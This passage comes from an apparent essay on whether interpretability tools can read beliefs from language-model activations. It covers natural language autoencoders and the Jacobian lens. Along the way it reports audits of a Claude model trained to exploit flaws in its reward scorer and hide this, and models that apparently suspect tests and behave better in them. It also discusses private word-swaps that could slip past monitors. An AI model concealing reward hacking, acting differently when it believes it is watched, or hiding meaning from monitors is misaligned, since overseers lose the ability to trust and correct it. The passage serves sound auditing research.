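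This is closer to belief than a cluster of related words is, because "these numbers average about 500" can be true or false, and the model revises it as new numbers arrive. But the experiment tested only whether the model uses that state to predict the next number, and a state that did nothing else would be hard to distinguish from the prediction itself. The researchers could also ask the model whether the average is above 400, or offer it a bet on the next ten numbers, and see whether steering changes those answers. It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond numbers. Cities don't lie on a scale as numbers do, although a model could be more or less confident that the tower is in Paris or Rome.

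### Results that count against belief

The checklist below applies these tests to a cluster that supposedly encodes the belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, together with any marker that the model accepts the claim. Failing one test rarely settles the question, because another part of the model may take over when the cluster is removed, and an intervention that is too strong can damage almost anything the model does.

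| Test | Result that counts against the belief reading | Likelier explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the cluster | Removing matched control sets does as much harm | General damage |
| Ask other questions about the tower after the removal | The model has also forgotten its height and builder | The cluster represents the tower |
| Amplify the cluster | "Paris" also becomes likelier as the location of the Colosseum | The cluster promotes a topic or a word |
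| Change the fact to Rome | The model says "Rome" but still places the tower in France | The edit changed one answer |
| Ask from the other direction | The model denies that Rome has the tower | The edit changed a link from the name to an answer |
| Check facts that should stay the same | The Louvre moves to Rome as well, whichever method makes the change | The cluster represents Parisian landmarks in general |
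| Challenge the claim | Bare repetition of "It is in Rome" changes the model's view as much as good evidence does | The model is deferring to the user |
| Ask for plans and bets | The stated probability changes but the choices do not | The cluster affects what the model reports |
| Compare the choices with the stated probability | The choices change but the stated probability does not | The cluster affects goals or caution |

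## Translating activations into sentences

With clusters, probes and interventions, the researcher has to put the proposition into words. Some newer tools take an activation and output English text. This text can be wrong about the activation, and the errors are easy to overlook because the English is fluent. A sentence such as "the model thinks the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" fills each role, affirms something and names an attitude, so it seems to supply everything that a list of active features lacks.

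### A log of thoughts

Chalmers says such a tool should ideally produce a "thought log" that lists an AI system's propositional attitudes as they change. His example log for a system playing chess includes the line "Judge (credence 0.8): If I move Qf8, I will win", where credence is the degree of belief. Other lines record the goal of winning, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. An entry about the tower might read "Judge (credence 0.99): The Eiffel Tower is in Paris".

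A complete log could be infinite, because a system that believes the tower is in Paris arguably also believes that it is in Paris or Madrid, in Paris or Oslo, and so on. Chalmers suggests logging only active judgments, or letting the researcher query the log.

Neither remedy addresses a further objection, that one log entry can cover two mechanisms that behave differently. Suppose one network has stored a direct answer to "Is the Eiffel Tower in Paris or Madrid?", while another looks up where the tower is and then applies a general routine for "or". The log would contain the same belief for both. If a researcher edits the stored location to Rome, the second network should now answer no, but the first may still answer yes. Chalmers proposes an extended log that records the mechanism behind each attitude, which would show the difference. But that requires the detailed circuit tracing that a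 plain-English log seemed to make unnecessary.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

Most earlier methods need the researcher to choose the propositions beforehand, but a natural language autoencoder (NLA) does not. Like a sparse autoencoder, it compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but the compressed version is English text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built an NLA from two copies of the model under study.

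1. The researchers run a text through the original model and record the residual stream at one word position in one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives a fixed prompt asking it to describe a vector. The recorded activation $h$ takes the place of one token's vector in that prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short passages, called the explanation.
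3. The other copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It reads the explanation, without the original text, and outputs a vector $\hat{h}$.
4. Training adjusts both copies to bring $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for explanations that lead to a smaller error.

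The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar{h}\|^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. If always guessing the average gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the score is 0.7.

This objective doesn't require readable text, and in some early runs the verbaliser's output turned into gibberish while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies some initial training. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and list what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each, then trained the verbaliser to produce these lists from the activations. A penalty then kept the verbaliser close to that style. The initial training brought the score to about 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

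The wording of an explanation therefore depends a good deal on Claude's guesses. The researchers acknowledge that their prompt "leads the witness". If an explanation describes the model as expecting or suspecting something, the verb may come from the style of the lists, so on its own it is weak evidence that the model has that attitude.

### Hidden motives and suspected tests

The best evidence for NLAs comes from audits. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. This motive produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into recipes. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without seeing the training data, an AI auditor with an NLA identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts. Without an NLA, it succeeded in less than 3 per cent, even with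 other interpretability tools.

The verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its descriptions might have come from what it had learned about the flaws instead of from the activation. However, an NLA trained on a later layer of the same model described individual habits but not the scoring system behind them. The choice of layer shouldn't have mattered so much if the descriptions came only from what the verbaliser had learned.

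A second use bears more directly on attitudes, such as a model's suspicion that it is being tested. In a simulated blackmail scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 gave no sign of this suspicion in its written reasoning, but an explanation of one activation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Anthropic found signs of such suspicion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive coding and on 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. It found them in less than 1 per cent of real conversations.

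Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these readings against the model's actual belief, so they changed things that should affect that belief. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to reduce signs in the readings that the model suspected a test. Pushing the activations towards a direction associated with being tested increased these signs, and pushing them away from it reduced them.

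Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They object that a state that tracks whether a prompt looks artificial would respond to all these changes in the same way as a belief about being tested. This is a good objection, and a researcher could address it by writing clumsy, exam-like requests and adding credible evidence that a real person needs the answer. The evidence should weaken a belief about being tested but not a response to the format.

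### The girl in the white jacket who wasn't there

NLA explanations also sometimes contain made-up details. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a carrot and a rabbit, one explanation quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, another explanation named a chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was right in 64 per cent of its claims about themes, 28 per cent of those that named an entity and 24 per cent of those that gave a detail. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. More than three-quarters of each NLA's claims were unsupported or contradicted by the source text.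 In the NLAs that the team trained on three open models, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading explanations for their themes and trusting a specific claim more if it recurs at several word positions. This is sensible advice for an auditor looking for leads, but a theme only identifies a topic, which a cluster could already do. Anyone who wants to know whether the activation represented the tower as being in Paris needs the specific claim, which is the part NLAs most often get wrong.

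### Why a false sentence can score well

A sentence can get a high reconstruction score and still be wrong, even though the reconstructor has nothing else to work from. Suppose that topic accounts for 99 per cent of the variation among some activations, and the other 1 per cent depends on whether the text affirms or denies a claim, with both equally common. A sentence that gives the topic perfectly but omits the claim scores 0.99. If it instead gets the claim backwards every time, it scores 0.96, because the error vector is twice as long and its square four times as large.

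Šekrst and Geld frame the general point as a distinction between identifying and describing. "The Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both identify Texas. Only the second indicates how a model might get from Dallas to the answer "Austin", but a reconstructor that needed only "Texas" would do equally well with either.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* tested the problem directly on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. Claude wrote the initial lists for two NLAs, normally for the first but trying to make every statement false for the second. After training, their scores were nearly equal, at 0.70 and 0.68, but only 7.6 per cent of the first NLA's claims and 0.7 per cent of the second's were plausible given the text. Even the false lists usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may have been enough for much of the reconstruction.

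In another run, every initial list ended with a call to destroy Carthage. Training removed that sentence within 100 steps, because it was the same for every activation and took up space without helping the reconstructor. Training evidently discards uninformative text, but it can keep a false statement if it helps with reconstruction.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) tested explanations from a released Qwen NLA by replacing one claim at a time with a false alternative and measuring whether reconstruction got worse. The explanations scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the score depended noticeably on only about 2 per cent of the 1,517 specific claims. The 2 per cent figure is a lower bound, because a similar measurement detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. Paraphrasing the explanations did little harm, while masking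 their content words ruined the reconstruction, so the score seems to depend mostly on the gist.

The verbaliser and reconstructor could also learn a private meaning for a word. If the verbaliser wrote "Rome" for Paris and "Paris" for Rome in every explanation, and the reconstructor reversed the swap, every score would stay the same, but a human reader would be wrong about the tower. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out consistent relabelling of this kind. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing explanations or translating them into French reduced accuracy only slightly, which is evidence against codes hidden in the phrasing. But these tests would not reveal the Paris and Rome swap, because paraphrasing and translation would preserve it.

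### Right conversation, wrong account

A reader's performance can show whether the claims in an explanation are informative, which reconstruction scores can't. Denamganaï gave a language model the explanation of an activation and several short accounts of the conversation it came from, one true and the others with one or two claims changed. As in Garg's comparison of truth probes, the gain is the share of the distance from a floor to a perfect score that the model covers, and the floor here is its score when explanations are shuffled between conversations. The gain was 12 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and about 25 per cent for Gemma-3-12B, compared with 92 to 100 per cent for a judge that read the conversation itself. The explanations were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent for Qwen.

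Readers already have the conversation, so an NLA would be more useful for telling them about the model's own processing. Denamganaï therefore tested whether an NLA's explanations revealed when a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and checked the hint's actual effect by rerunning the model without it. The activation contained this information, since a linear probe could find it there, but the explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of the information.

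Lek and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They gave a judge either the right explanation or the explanation of a closely related text with a different answer, as with "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". During training, the advantage of the right explanation rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 to 1.2–2.4 on a logarithmic scale. By the end, the judge typically gave the correct answer about 3 to 11 times as much probability with the right explanation as with the other, so explanations carry information beyond the broad topic. But the twelve tasks behind these figures covered properties such as sentiment, tense and whether a name was present, so they don't show that an NLA's explanations can describe who lent what to whom.

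In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) also obtained largely positive results with four open models. They applied NLAs to the difference between the activations of a model trained to conceal a secret word and those of the original model, and recovered the word in most cases. But a secret word is a concept, and naming it requires no binding. Most of the critical results come from models far smaller than Claude Opus 4.6. The NLA for Opus 4.6 got a larger share of its claims right, so the problem may be less severe in larger models than those results suggest.

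### An Eiffel Tower test for an NLA

With some additions, the seven test sentences can show whether an NLA reads the claim from the activation or adds it. The verbaliser is itself a language model that has learned where the Eiffel Tower is, so it might write "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" even if it detected only the tower. The researcher should add "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" and some claims that no model could have learned, such as "Marie's spare key is in the blue drawer".

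Each sentence should end with the same neutral words, such as "That was the first line." The researcher records activations there as well as at the end of the claim, so that the verbaliser can't succeed just by reporting a final word or a question mark. A judge reads each explanation and decides which of two closely matched sentences it came from. If shuffled explanations give 50 per cent accuracy and the real ones 90 per cent, the gain is 80 per cent.

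Next, the researcher edits the explanation of the plain statement and runs the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. A separately trained reconstructor is better because it wouldn't share any private code with the model that wrote the explanation.

| Edit to the explanation | If the activation carried the claim | If it carried only the topic |
|---|---|---|
| "in Paris" becomes "in the French capital" | Little change | Little change |
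| "in Paris" becomes "not in Paris" | The result moves away from the recorded activation and towards the one for the denial | Little change, or the same change as when "not" appears anywhere else |
| The tower and Paris swap roles | The result moves towards the activation for the swapped sentence | Little change |
| "Marie believes" goes in front | The result moves towards the activation for Marie's belief | The result moves towards any text that mentions Marie |

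A failure here would be hard to interpret because Dingeto's measurements missed most of what was known to be present. A success would be more informative, and the researcher could follow it with an intervention.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have already done something similar. They told Claude Opus 4.6 that even numbers would be rewarded, and when the user then asked for an odd number, the model usually gave an even one. They changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in an explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, although the edit mentioned no particular number. The researchers take this as evidence that the explanation captured the model's belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld reply that the added vector may work like a new instruction in the prompt, and that the state could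 equally represent the task or a tendency towards one kind of output. The effect was also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

The Eiffel Tower example allows a stricter version of the test. After changing "in Paris" to "in Rome", the researcher would ask which country the tower is in and where the Colosseum and the Louvre are. Only the answer about the tower should change. After the same edit to "Marie believes the Eiffel Tower is in Paris", the model's answer about what Marie thinks should change, but its answer about where the tower is should still be Paris. If both answers change, the explanation added a distinction between Marie's view and the model's that the activation did not reflect.

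### The Jacobian lens

An NLA can invent details because a language model writes its output. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in July 2026, has no writer. It lists the words that an activation disposes the model to say, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* derives this list from the effects of small changes. If one nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the final layer shifts a little at that position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of those rates of change. The researchers average it over positions and a thousand prompts:

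$$J_\ell = \Big\langle \frac{\partial x_{L,s}}{\partial x_{\ell,t}} \Big\rangle_{s \ge t}$$

Here $x_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, $L$ is the final layer, $s$ is position $t$ or a later one, and the angle brackets denote the average. The researchers multiply an activation by this average matrix, then apply the model's usual output step to score every word in its vocabulary.

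Because the effect is averaged across contexts, a direction that makes "Paris" more likely in only one unusual context gets a low score. A direction that does so across many contexts gets a high score, even if the model isn't about to say the word. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) therefore interprets the lens as an expectation over the model's anticipated outputs, and describes it as approximate.

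Each word has its own direction at each layer. The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of activation space that combines a few of these directions, typically no more than 25. It never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations. The researchers compare it to the global workspace proposed in neuroscience. According to that theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate reasoning when the brain broadcasts it widely.

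### Swapping spiders for ants

To test what the J-space does, the researchers swapped two words' coordinates. If an activation has 0.9 of "spider" and 0.1 of "ant", the swap makes these 0.1 and 0.9 and doesn't change anything at right angles to the two directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". After the swap, its top answer was "6", although neither animal's name appeared in the prompt or the answer. Across 50 such two-step questions, swaps produced the expected answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in Haiku 4.5. Swapping "spider" worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the effect probably isn't just due to the "spider" direction containing a bit of "8".

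The researchers then represented concepts by a different method and split each representation into the part inside the J-space and the part outside it. The table shows how often swapping each part produced the intended result.

| Task | J-space part | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an item the model has silently chosen | 59% | 5% |
| Answering a two-step question | 61% | 28% |

When the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the figures for "the rest" fell to zero and 6 per cent. A small share of the activation therefore accounts for most of the effect in these tasks, so the variance a cluster explains is not a reliable measure of its importance.

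Other tasks bypassed the J-space. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. This result is hard to classify on a dispositional account of belief, because the model's answers and its writing point to different languages. A researcher who tested only the answers would have concluded too quickly that the swap had changed the model's belief about the passage.

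### What a list of words leaves out

These results fall far short of showing a changed belief. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" in prompts about France's capital, language and continent, the model's answers became those for China. Because every answer changed to fit, a simpler reading is that the model was answering questions about China, rather than that it now believed France's capital was Beijing. Swapping "Paris" for "Rome" when the model works out which country the Eiffel Tower is in would have the same ambiguity, so the researcher would also have to ask about the Louvre to tell the two readings apart.

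For all seven test sentences, the lens might return "Paris", "tower" and "France". It can't return "Eiffel Tower" as one item if the name takes several tokens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) extends this kind of reading to longer names, but its output is still a ranking of concepts, which doesn't show what is inside what. The J-space may not contain that information, since Dawlah and colleagues' probe for roles did no better there than on an equally large random part of the residual stream.

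Single words can hint at an attitude. During safety tests, "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, and removing the directions for those words could bring out harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. We would expect this if the model had behaved well partly because it took the scenario to be unreal. The change in behaviour makes this better evidence than an NLA's sentence alone. But "fictional" doesn't identify what is fictional. Beside "Paris" and "tower", it could reflect a story about the real tower or a doubt about whether the tower is in Paris.

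Whether a model accepts something may also depend on activity outside the J-space. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that swapping an internal state lowered a model's acceptance rate from 0.467 to zero. Swapping only the J-space part left the rate between 0.450 and 0.467, while swapping only the remainder lowered it to zero. A random change of the same size lowered the rate only to 0.350, so general damage doesn't explain the drop. Words such as "but" and "incorrectly" were readable at the same position, but changing them barely affected what the model accepted.
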